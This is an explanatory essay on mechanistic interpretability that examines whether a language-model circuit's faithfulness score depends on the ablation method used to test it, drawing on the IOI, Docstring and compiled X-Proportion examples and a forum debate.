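# Whether a circuit's faithfulness can be defined apart from the ablation used to test it

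## Circuits, ablation and the faithfulness score

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs. Much of the work on language models involves looking for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. They test this claim by ablating the rest of the network, which means overwriting its activity with values that no longer carry information about the input, and checking whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the intact model's behaviour when everything else is ablated.

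A component of a network always outputs some list of numbers, so ablating it means choosing other numbers to replace them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argued that this choice partly determines which task the circuit has to perform, and that a set of prompts on its own therefore has no correct circuit. If they are right, nobody can say how faithful a circuit is before specifying an ablation. The dispute over whether a better definition could avoid this problem depends on the details of how a test is run.

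### The network as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a list of numbers for each token position and updates these lists over a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these components connect through a shared channel called the residual stream. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it.

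The stream does no processing of its own. It is a running sum, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ the combined output of that layer's heads and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the output of its MLP. After the last layer the network converts the sum into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores at the final position give its prediction of the next token.

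The input to an attention head in the ninth layer is the sum of the token's original encoding and the separate outputs of all the heads and MLPs in earlier layers, so a researcher can change one term and leave the others alone. This justifies drawing the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in most of this literature, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and, according to Khadka (2026) in *MechRL*, roughly 32,000 edges. A circuit is a subgraph, and its complement is the rest of the graph.

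### Indirect object identification

The circuit that other researchers have re-examined most often comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It concerns indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, in two name orders. If A is the right answer and B is the other name, the completed sentence above has the order BABA. Putting Mary before John in the first clause changes the order to ABBA but leaves the answer the same. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

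Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to 26 heads. Some of them detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Their output feeds a group of heads that steers attention away from the repeated name. The "name mover" heads at the end of the sentence then copy the remaining name. Eight of the 26 are backup heads, which normally do little or none of this copying and take it over only when an experimenter knocks out the regular name movers.

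Testing the circuit also requires corrupted prompts, which keep the form of the originals but lack the information needed to solve the task. For IOI, these prompts use three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The next word is still likely to be a name, but no name repeats, so there is no correct answer. Researchers call this the ABC distribution.

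### What goes in place of an activation

Miller and colleagues write the ablated model in the notation of causal inference:

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every activation a outside the circuit C

Here M is the intact model, x the prompt, a an internal activation and ã its replacement. The "do" marks an intervention, in which the experimenter sets a to ã regardless of what the network would have computed. Components inside the circuit still compute their own outputs, but from inputs that now mix genuine and replaced signals. A head in the circuit can therefore output something during the test that it never outputs in the intact model, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) explains.

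The formula does not specify ã. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average activation over a set of prompts, the reference distribution. Resample ablation, which many papers call activation patching or interchange ablation, sets it to the component's activation on one other prompt, the donor.

A made-up example of subject-verb agreement shows how zero, mean and resample ablation differ. The original prompt, "The keys on the cabinet", should be followed by "are", and the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", by "is". Suppose that a head outside the circuit outputs two numbers. The first is 5 on every prompt and signals that a verb comes next; the second is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. On the plural prompt, the head outputs (5, +1). Zero ablation replaces this with (0, 0), mean ablation over equal numbers of singular and plural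 prompts gives (5, 0), and resampling from the singular prompt gives (5, −1). Mean and resample ablation keep the 5 because it is the same on every prompt. They remove only what varies across the reference distribution, while zero ablation also removes the constant.

Researchers disagree about whether ablation should remove the constant. Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation as a fixed offset; they also found its results noisy. Mean ablation has a different weakness. In the example, it sets the head's output to (5, 0), which the head never produces on any prompt. Arthur Conmy and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), relay the argument that both zeros and means take the network too far from activations that can actually occur. The donor's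 (5, −1) does occur, but it comes from a different sentence and favors the wrong verb. Hanna and colleagues expected mean ablation and resampling to give similar results in practice.

The information that mean or resample ablation removes depends on the prompts used as well as the method. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts, which contain three different names. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, which the circuit is supposed to detect. They also averaged within each sentence template, so information about the grammatical role of each token position survived the ablation. The choice of donor prompt matters in the same way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists what different corruptions of an IOI prompt can reveal. If the donor keeps both names and only switches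 which one repeats, the test traces the identity and position of the indirect object but misses components that detect repetition itself, because both prompts contain a repeated name. A donor with three new names reveals those components too.

A poor reference distribution can make an ablation test worthless. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. They scored the models by the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. With labels made of rare words, the intact model scored +1.13 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). When they replaced all heads outside their circuit with means taken over ordinary text, the score fell to −0.79. But it was about as low when they kept a random set of heads of the same size (−0.83) or no heads (−0.82). The low score is therefore not evidence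 against the circuit, because the replacement had pushed the network so far from its normal state that its score barely depended on which heads were kept. When the replacements came from prompts with the same form and the same pair of labels, the score fell by 0.47 nats with a slightly enlarged version of the circuit and by 0.98 with a random set.

### Six choices in one test

The replacement value is one of six settings that Miller and colleagues say a researcher has to fix before a circuit has a score. They reviewed seven earlier papers and found that no two made the same choice for all six. This section compares methods from two of those papers: the test of the IOI circuit and ACDC, a search algorithm by Conmy and colleagues. ACDC goes through the edges of a network and discards those whose removal barely changes the output.

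| Choice | Options | IOI circuit (Wang and colleagues) | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | heads | heads and MLPs |
| Component | node, edge, path | node | edge |
| Replacement value | zero, noise, mean, resample | mean | resample |
| Token positions | all, or those the circuit specifies | specified positions | all |
| Direction | destroy the signal, restore it | destroy | destroy |
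| Set | circuit, complement | complement | complement |

The granularity of the graph determines which components can be in a circuit's complement. In the graph Wang and colleagues used to test their circuit, only attention heads are removable nodes, so "everything outside the circuit" means the other heads. The MLPs keep running, although knocking out every MLP after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), by contrast, ablates MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards and leaves all attention heads and earlier neurons intact.

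Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Heimersheim and Nanda give a case in which the difference matters. Component A may influence the output C only through B, or it may influence C directly while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the effect. Replacing one connection at a time can distinguish these arrangements, but replacing whole nodes cannot. A finer method treats each complete path from input to output separately, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left this method out of their experiments because it is often impractical.

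Testers also have to consider token positions, because a head may matter at only one place in the sentence. The IOI circuit assigns its heads to positions, such as name movers to the last token, and a tester can keep a head's genuine output only at its assigned position or keep it everywhere. Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the final position. They state that the earlier positions, where the model stores the labels, ran as in the intact model, so the score is evidence about how the model reads stored information but not about how that information got there.

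The tests differ in which prompt they run and which part of the model they patch. The usual test runs the clean prompt, puts corrupted activations into the circuit's complement and checks whether performance holds. An alternative runs the corrupted prompt, puts clean activations into the circuit and checks whether performance returns. One can also corrupt the circuit on a clean prompt, expecting failure, or restore the complement on a corrupted prompt, expecting no improvement. The first two tests are not equivalent, although both check for good performance. Miller and colleagues point out that clean activations placed in the circuit can travel on through edges outside it, whereas corrupting every edge of the complement confines the clean signal to the circuit.

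Direction also affects which components a search will find. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that fires only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, since B is still corrupted, but destroying either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, destroying A does no visible damage because B suffices, and restoring either one brings the behaviour back. Real networks contain both arrangements, and the backup heads in the IOI circuit resemble the second.

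### From outputs to a score

One common score is the logit difference recovered, the ablated model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one as a percentage of the intact model's preference:

100 × (F(x)_correct − F(x)_incorrect) / (M(x)_correct − M(x)_incorrect)

Wang and colleagues found that their circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the intact model's 3.56, so the circuit reached 3.10, or 87% of the model's value. This percentage exceeds 100% if a circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and falls below zero if it favours the wrong one.

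The other common score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary:

KL = Σ p_M(t) · ln( p_M(t) / p_F(t) )

The sum runs over all tokens t and is zero only if the distributions are identical. Because logit difference depends on only two tokens and KL on all of them, they can give different results for the same circuit. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.03 and all other tokens together 0.37, and that ablation changes these to 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. That ratio is 20 in both cases, so the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. If the other tokens keep their relative shares, the KL divergence is 0.63 · ln 3 + 0.37 · ln(0.37/0.79), or about 0.41 nats. The circuit preserves the relative probability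 of the two names, but their combined probability falls from 0.63 to 0.21. Whether that drop counts against the circuit depends on whether the task includes predicting that a name comes next.

Many papers rescale the score so that an empty circuit gets 0 and the whole model gets 1. Hanna and colleagues use (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance, b is the intact model's performance on clean prompts and b′ is its performance on corrupted ones. Khadka rescales KL divergence as 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. Rescaling makes scores comparable across tasks, but it also makes them depend on the ablation a second time, because the ablation sets the zero point. Under resampling, an empty circuit gives the model's output for the donor prompt, which in the agreement example is a confident "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". Mean ablation has no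 donor prompt, so its zero point is different.

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it still matches the model when the same components are removed from both. This test exposes a circuit that contains only one of two parallel mechanisms. A circuit is minimal if each component affects the score once some set of the others is removed. Arora and colleagues use a simpler test of completeness, which is to ablate the circuit itself and check that none of the behaviour remains. All of these tests also use ablation, so they depend on the same choices as the faithfulness score.

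### A property of the circuit, or of the circuit and the test

Researchers commonly say that a circuit "is 87% faithful", which implies that the score is a property of the circuit alone. Alternatively, the score may describe the circuit and the test together, in which case the claim is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation used.

Researchers have not settled on one ablation, so the problem remains. Arora and colleagues, who look for circuits of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, evaluate them by mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, uses resampling on eight models from four families, arguing that zeros would confuse an edge's importance with the model's reaction to an unfamiliar input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation in its main experiments, though it describes zero as an arbitrary value and repeats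 the experiments with means.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues evaluate every circuit "together with a patching setting". They scored the 26 IOI heads on the rescaled measure, taking both the means and the resampled values from ABC prompts. The heads got 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling, so Hanna and colleagues' expectation that means and resampled values would roughly agree does not hold for the best-known circuit. Both scores can be right if faithfulness belongs to the circuit and the test together, but if it is a property of the circuit alone, at least one is wrong and there should be some way to find out which.

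## The view that the ablation determines the task

The dispute dates from July 2024, when Miller and colleagues published their paper, but some of the observations behind it were older. Wang and colleagues had noted that the means they used for ablation preserve the fact that a head outputs a name. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had reported in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that corrupting the prompt differently can change which heads of the IOI circuit an experimenter detects.

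The nearest forerunner of this view is an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, in which a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from the same phrase in Italian locates the components that track the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda offered this as practical advice on choosing donor prompts. Miller and colleagues went further, denying that prompts alone determine a correct circuit, and declined to recommend one ablation over the others.

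### Three published circuits under other ablations

Miller and colleagues began by re-testing published circuits. The 87% for the IOI circuit came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with means. But Wang and colleagues also specified which heads feed which, so Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the individual edges outside the circuit instead. The score rose to nearly 150%. This worried them because the edge test at the specified token positions matches the published hypothesis best. Resampling from ABC prompts gave lower scores than using means, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those outside the circuit, also lowered the scores.

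Less conspicuous settings also mattered. The circuit scored higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, and its score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues computed the means from more ABC prompts. The score also depended on whether they averaged the logit differences before computing a percentage or computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. Prompt by prompt, it recovers 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues computed the percentages first, the IOI scores were substantially higher. Scores on single prompts ranged from below zero to tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the intact model's logit difference, which is the denominator, is close to zero on some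 prompts.

The second circuit belongs to a four-layer transformer without MLPs that completes Python docstrings, the comments that describe a function's arguments. If the function lists the arguments "file, run, client" and the docstring has covered the first two, the next name should be "client". The circuit's discoverers resampled whole heads and counted how often the right name got the highest score. Miller and colleagues report that the circuit would have looked worse if the discoverers had resampled edges instead, and better if they had mean-ablated edges. Restricting the heads to the token positions that the circuit specifies sharply lowered the circuit's score, whether nodes or edges were ablated.

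*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports figures for the same circuit under resampling. The intact model's logit difference is 0.48. Keeping the circuit's eight heads and all the connections between them gives −0.62, and keeping only the 37 edges that the original researchers thought important gives −1.6. On average, the specified circuit gives a wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

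In the third case, the language model Pythia-2.8B is given "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", then "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of", and should continue with "football". The score is the share of prompts on which the model rates the correct sport above the other two, out of football, basketball and baseball, so guessing gives 33%. Miller and colleagues got about 33% when they mean-ablated the entire model. When they used resampling instead, the entire ablated model and the circuit both scored 0%.

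The 0% score is below chance because each donor prompt named a player of a different sport, so the resampled activations carried a definite wrong answer. If the donors had come evenly from all three sports, a third of them would have carried the right answer by luck. Miller and colleagues do not treat the score as a refutation of the original work, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

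### A compiled model with two correct circuits

None of these cases shows which score is right, because nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer without training, so the algorithm is known exactly.

The program X-Proportion reads a string of characters and outputs, at every position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". With tⱼ for the character at position j, the output at position i is

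yᵢ = (1/i) · Σ [tⱼ = x], summed over j from 1 to i

where the bracket is 1 if the character is an x and 0 otherwise. The compiled model has two layers, but its first attention layer and second MLP do nothing. The first MLP (MLP 0) marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The attention head in the second layer averages these marks over all positions up to the current one. To do so, it needs the marks, which come from MLP 0, and the position of each character, which comes straight from the input along an edge of its own. That edge also carries the identities of the characters, but the head makes no use of them.

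Miller and colleagues give a clean input and a corrupted one that show what each ablation does:

| | Clean input: y, x, z, x, w | Donor: z, w, w, y, x |
|---|---|---|
| Positions (from the input) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Marks (from MLP 0) | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Model's output | 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2 |

Resampling the edge from MLP 0 to the head changes the output from the clean row to the donor's, so this edge belongs in the circuit. Resampling the edge from the input to the head changes nothing, because the head receives the same positions from the donor input as from the clean one, so a researcher who tests with resampling will leave this edge out.

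Zero ablation also wipes out the positions, so the head can no longer restrict its average to the characters so far. If it spread its attention evenly over the whole string, for example, it would output 0.4 everywhere, which is right only at the last position. A researcher who tests with zeros therefore has to keep the edge. The two tests produce different circuits even though they use the same prompts, correct answers and network.

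This disagreement had already affected published results without anyone noticing. Conmy and colleagues had used X-Proportion and a second compiled model, Reverse, which outputs a list backwards, to evaluate ACDC and two other search algorithms, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can ablate without changing the output much. Head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of the effect of ablating them. Conmy and colleagues scored each algorithm by the area under a curve of true against false positives, which is 1 if the algorithm ranks every edge of the correct circuit above every other edge.

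| Algorithm | X-Proportion, as first tested | Reverse, as first tested | Both models, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 0.200 | perfect |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.525 | 0.193 | perfect |
| Head importance scoring | 0.679 | 0.577 | perfect |

Conmy and colleagues had taken as correct the circuits that zero ablation requires, but the algorithms searched with activations from corrupted inputs, so the poor results in the first two columns don't necessarily mean the algorithms failed. Miller and colleagues instead took as correct the edges that resampling requires. They also changed subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to rank edges, rather than rank components and keep every edge between two important ones. After these changes, all three algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly. Researchers often judge new search algorithms by their overlap with published circuits,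 and a low overlap may reflect only a different ablation.

Conmy and colleagues had run ACDC with zero ablation too, and it scored 1.000 on both models against their original answer key, which also used zeros. ACDC therefore scores perfectly whenever the search and the answer key use the same ablation, so its score does not establish which answer key is right.

X-Proportion is the strongest case for Miller and colleagues' view because the usual explanations for ambiguity do not apply. The model has no backup heads, and the researchers know the whole algorithm, so better measurement could not uncover a missing fact. Miller and colleagues still conclude that "The ablation partly determines the task," because researchers have to decide whether working with positions is part of what the circuit must do, which the prompts do not specify.

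The earlier setup complicates the diagnosis, because Conmy and colleagues report that they randomised the positional encodings in their corrupted inputs. Without this change, their searches missed components that depend on position alone. Resampling from such donors destroys the positions just as zeros do, so the edge belongs in the circuit. If the runs with low scores included this change, constant positions cannot fully explain those scores. Whether the edge counts therefore depends on whether position varies across the donor prompts, not on the choice between zeros and resampling.

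### Scores, circuits and tasks

Miller and colleagues' paper supports three claims of increasing strength: that a circuit's score, the best circuit, and the task each vary with the ablation. They move quickly from one claim to the next, writing that with other methods, earlier researchers might have found a different circuit and "therefore, a different underlying algorithm". Neither step necessarily follows, because a new ablation could change every circuit's score by the same amount without changing which circuit is best, and two different circuits could perform the same task.

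Their measurements show that scores vary, but much of the variation has no bearing on tasks. For example, node and edge ablation give different scores partly because they test different subgraphs. Keeping the eight Docstring heads with all their connections keeps 464 edges, while the circuit as specified has 37. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the edges that the search had selected. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit specified by edges needs an edge test, and one specified by token positions needs a test at those positions. The circuit's specification therefore determines the right settings, and the low Docstring scores at the specified positions count against the published circuit, whose heads apparently matter at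 other positions in the prompt.

The size of the set used for the means affects only how accurately they are estimated. An average over a handful of ABC prompts still depends on the particular names in them, and a larger set brings it closer to the value the experimenter wanted. Averaging before or after taking percentages summarises the same runs in two ways. The differences between name orders and between single prompts arise while the ablation stays fixed, so they cannot show that the ablation changes anything. They show that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but misses it badly on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues suspect that such a circuit's average looks good partly because errors cancel, and they urge researchers to report the worst cases as well.

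For IOI, the gap between mean and resample ablation is not better evidence for this view. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, both kinds of replacement came from ABC prompts. Both therefore remove information about which names occur and whether one repeats, but keep the form of the sentence and the fact that a name comes next. By the reasoning that applies to X-Proportion, the circuit has the same task in both tests. Yet the 26 heads did much worse with resampling than with means, so something other than the task must account for the difference. One possible explanation is that resampling brings in three particular names from the donor prompt, which an average over many prompts would blur together.

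In the sports case, a defender of Miller and colleagues could reply that the task did change, from naming the sport under mean ablation to naming it under resampling while the rest of the network pushes the output toward another sport. But this reply counts every change in the test's difficulty as a change of task. That makes it true by definition that the ablation determines the task, so the experiments provide no further support for the claim.

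There is separate evidence that the best circuit varies with the ablation. Zhang and colleagues scored the eight Docstring heads and a 129-edge circuit found by ACDC on a scale where the intact model scores 1. The heads scored closer to 1 under mean ablation (1.017 against 0.729), but the ACDC circuit scored closer under resample ablation (0.918 against 0.765). Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC twice on the Docstring task with the same threshold and obtained 98 edges when ablating with corrupted activations and 177 when ablating with zeros.

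Senthil Kumar found circuits for the Docstring task using resample ablation, then re-tested them using mean ablation. Circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B dropped to an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B kept an accuracy of 0.92. A circuit that works under one ablation can therefore fail completely under another. Senthil Kumar explains this by the number of edges ablated, without referring to tasks. The choice of replacement seems to matter more when the test ablates more edges, and circuits that survive a change of ablation generally keep most of the graph.

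The weakest step in this argument is the inference from different circuits to different tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", is later given "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and used a mixed set as a control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

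The circuits differed from band to band, and rare and common tokens therefore seemed to use different mechanisms. But edges found with one band also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on a single band selected different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the prompts and not the ablation, so they have not shown that circuits found under different ablations are equally interchangeable. But their results do show that a search can return different edges while the task and the computation stay the same, so the 98 and 177 edges for Docstring do not establish that ACDC was searching for two different algorithms.

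### What the circuit has to supply

This objection does not apply to X-Proportion, because researchers know what the disputed edge carries and how the head uses it. More generally, under mean and resample ablation, the rest of the model still supplies whatever is constant across the reference distribution (in X-Proportion, the list of positions), so the circuit has to supply only what varies (the pattern of x's). Under zero ablation, the circuit has to supply both.

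Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to IOI. They write that researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides that the next word should be a name, and mean ablation if they take that decision for granted and want only the choice of name. The reasoning is sound as far as it concerns the information that mean ablation preserves. Their experiments did not test it, though, because those on the IOI circuit used mean and resample ablation but not zero ablation. A test with zero ablation would also be hard to interpret, since a circuit might contain the mechanism for expecting a name and still fail because zeros remove the fixed offset that later components may need.

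*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), provides a better example in a trained model. They trained small models on Python code with nearly all weights forced to zero, which makes the circuits small enough to read. In one task, a program creates a variable as either a set or a string, and the model later has to follow the variable's name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. In the circuit for this task, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the variable. A second head, working from the end of the prompt, uses the name to find that place and retrieves the type.

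The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the type. If the experimenter takes replacement values from the other prompt of the pair, every activation still carries the right name, so the circuit doesn't need the part that copies the name. If the replacement values are means over the training data, they don't carry the name, because programs use many different names, and the circuit has to include the copying. Neither test uses zeros, so the difficulties with zeros don't arise. As with the positions in X-Proportion, the reference distribution decides which information the circuit receives without having to compute it. It would be more accurate to say that the reference distribution determines the circuit's task than that the kind of ablation does.

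Gao and colleagues, however, say that mean ablation yields more complete circuits and that patching between the prompts of a pair leaves out a part that is critical for the task. This assumes that keeping track of the name was part of the task all along. Miller and colleagues could describe the same two circuits as correct answers to two different questions. The two groups would predict the same outcome for every experiment and agree on how the network works, but they disagree about whether anything besides the ablation determines what the circuit should contain. In this example, something else plausibly does, because a program may create several variables, and nobody can tell whether a given one is a set without knowing which one it is.

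The disagreement is partly about the word "task", which these papers define differently. Miller and colleagues define it as a type of problem the model must solve to predict the next token. Zhang and colleagues define it by a distribution of prompts, a rule that gives the right answer for each prompt, and a measure of success, and they specify the ablation separately. In this sense, X-Proportion has the same task under zero ablation and under resampling, because the inputs, right answers and measure of error are identical. Conmy and colleagues define a task by two sets of prompts, one on which the behaviour occurs and one on which it does not. They take the replacement values from the second set, so their definition of the task includes the reference distribution.

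Whether the ablation determines the task thus depends partly on how the task is defined. It cannot on Zhang and colleagues' definition, and it trivially does on Conmy and colleagues', at least through the choice of donors. But on either definition, prompts, right answers and a measure of success do not together specify how much of the computation a circuit has to contain. X-Proportion proves this for a network whose workings are fully known, and the Python example shows that the gap also appears in networks that learned their task from data.

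The ablation need not determine the task. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to consider exactly which task they expect a circuit to perform. For IOI, they recommend choosing zero or mean ablation according to what the researcher wants to know. The question therefore comes before the ablation, as the first people to reply to the paper pointed out.

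## The view that a clearly stated question determines the ablation

Miller and colleagues also presented their argument in an online forum post. One commenter accepted the experiments but concluded instead that there is a correct kind of ablation for a question if researchers state it clearly enough. Different ablations would then give different scores because they answer different questions, and a score would look arbitrary only when nobody had said what it was meant to measure.

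### From questions to replacement values

The commenter matched replacement values to what a researcher might want to know:

| Question | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| How could one reproduce the behaviour from scratch? | zeros |
| What happens in the typical case, over some set of prompts? | resampled activations, or their mean as an approximation |
| What happens in the worst case? | the most damaging values |

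The second row caused some argument. The commenter doubted that anyone would want mean ablation except as a cheaper version of resampling. One of the paper's authors replied that it is no cheaper, since both methods simply overwrite activations, and that means have a use of their own because resampling pushes the model toward one particular wrong output. The commenter then explained that the version of resampling they had in mind was a more expensive one, which averages the results over all the donors. Let f(x, y) be the output when the circuit's own values are x and the complement's activations are y, and let E be the average over the reference distribution. The three procedures are

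- resampling from one donor: f(x, y)
- mean ablation: f(x, E[y])
- averaging over all donors: E[f(x, y)]

The commenter regarded the first two as cheap approximations to the third.

One resampled run is a noisy sample of the third quantity, and the average of many such runs converges on it. Mean ablation need not converge on it, however many prompts go into the mean, because f of the average y generally equals the average of f(y) only if f is linear in y. If y is a single number and f is smooth, the gap is roughly half the second derivative of f times the variance of y. Suppose a head outside the circuit outputs +1 on half the donors and −1 on the other half, and a later component replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Resampling from a single donor then gives 1 or 0, averaging over donors gives 0.5, and mean ablation gives 0.

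Mean ablation and resample ablation are hard to distinguish when the mean is taken over few prompts, since a mean over one prompt is just a resampled activation. The forum post suggests this is why the IOI circuit's score rises as more prompts go into the means. An average over a few prompts is noisy and still pushes the model towards particular wrong names. Averaging over more prompts reduces that noise, so the ablation only removes information.

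The discussion also showed that "mean ablation" is ambiguous unless the reference distribution is specified. Miller and colleagues had recommended zero ablation for an IOI circuit including the mechanism that makes the model predict a name. A commenter pointed out that replacing activations with their means over ordinary web text should work just as well. One author agreed and called the original wording imprecise.

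This is right about names, but zeros can remove things that web-text means preserve. Means computed separately for each token position still carry information about position, because the position is the same in every text being averaged. In the compiled X-Proportion model, the disputed edge would be in the circuit if we ablated with zeros but not if we ablated with these means.

Zero ablation also corresponds only loosely to the question of what it takes to rebuild a behaviour from scratch. Anyone rebuilding IOI would need a mechanism that calls for a name, but could supply a fixed offset as a constant. Zero ablation removes both, so the test would require the circuit to produce the offset too, although the question doesn't.

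An experimenter who could insert any numbers at all could probably disrupt almost any circuit, so a question about the worst case has to specify which values are allowed. Some proofs about networks rely on worst cases of this kind. The question also has to specify whether "worst" refers to the replacement values or the prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output, under resample ablation, had the largest KL divergence from the intact model's. It found that the IOI and Docstring circuits failed to match the model even on harmless inputs from the original task.

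### Necessity, sufficiency and the routes an effect can take

The commenter applied the same reasoning to choosing which part to overwrite. Two of the four possible tests measure whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and two measure whether it is necessary.

| Test | Prompt | Result if the circuit is right | Property tested | Can the circuit act through the complement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
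| Ablate the complement | clean | behaviour survives | sufficiency | no |
| Restore the circuit | corrupted | behaviour returns | sufficiency | yes |
| Ablate the circuit | clean | behaviour fails | necessity | yes |
| Restore the complement | corrupted | behaviour stays absent | necessity | no |

The last column separates direct from indirect effects. A direct effect reaches the output through the circuit's own connections, while an indirect effect passes through the complement, meaning the components outside the circuit. Overwriting the complement fixes its values, so it cannot relay anything from the circuit. Overwriting the circuit instead lets the complement's values change in response.

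The commenter described the two sufficiency tests in this way, but linked ablating the circuit with direct effects and restoring the complement with indirect ones. This pairing seems reversed, because a backup head outside the circuit can compensate when an experimenter ablates the circuit, but not when the experimenter has already fixed the backup head's output.

The word "sufficient" is ambiguous, as a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" when it detects both words. On a corrupted prompt of random words, restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to bring "Prize" back, because that output already reflects what the head and the two words contributed. But if the experimenter starts from the clean prompt and corrupts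 everything else, three connections have to stay clean: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron.

Restoring activations can recover the model's behavior with only a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that the whole signal passes through, while ablating all other components preserves the behavior only if the full circuit is kept. Someone who asks which components are sufficient has to say which test they mean.

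### What the patching guides recommend

Practical guides to activation patching also match methods to questions. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploring a network from confirming a hypothesis about it. For exploration, they recommend donor prompts that differ from the original in one small respect, to help reveal what each component tracks. For confirmation, they recommend a wide range of donors that together vary everything the proposed circuit computes. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that respond to the person, but misses those that detect political leaders in general or predict the name of a country, since these would respond the same way to both prompts.

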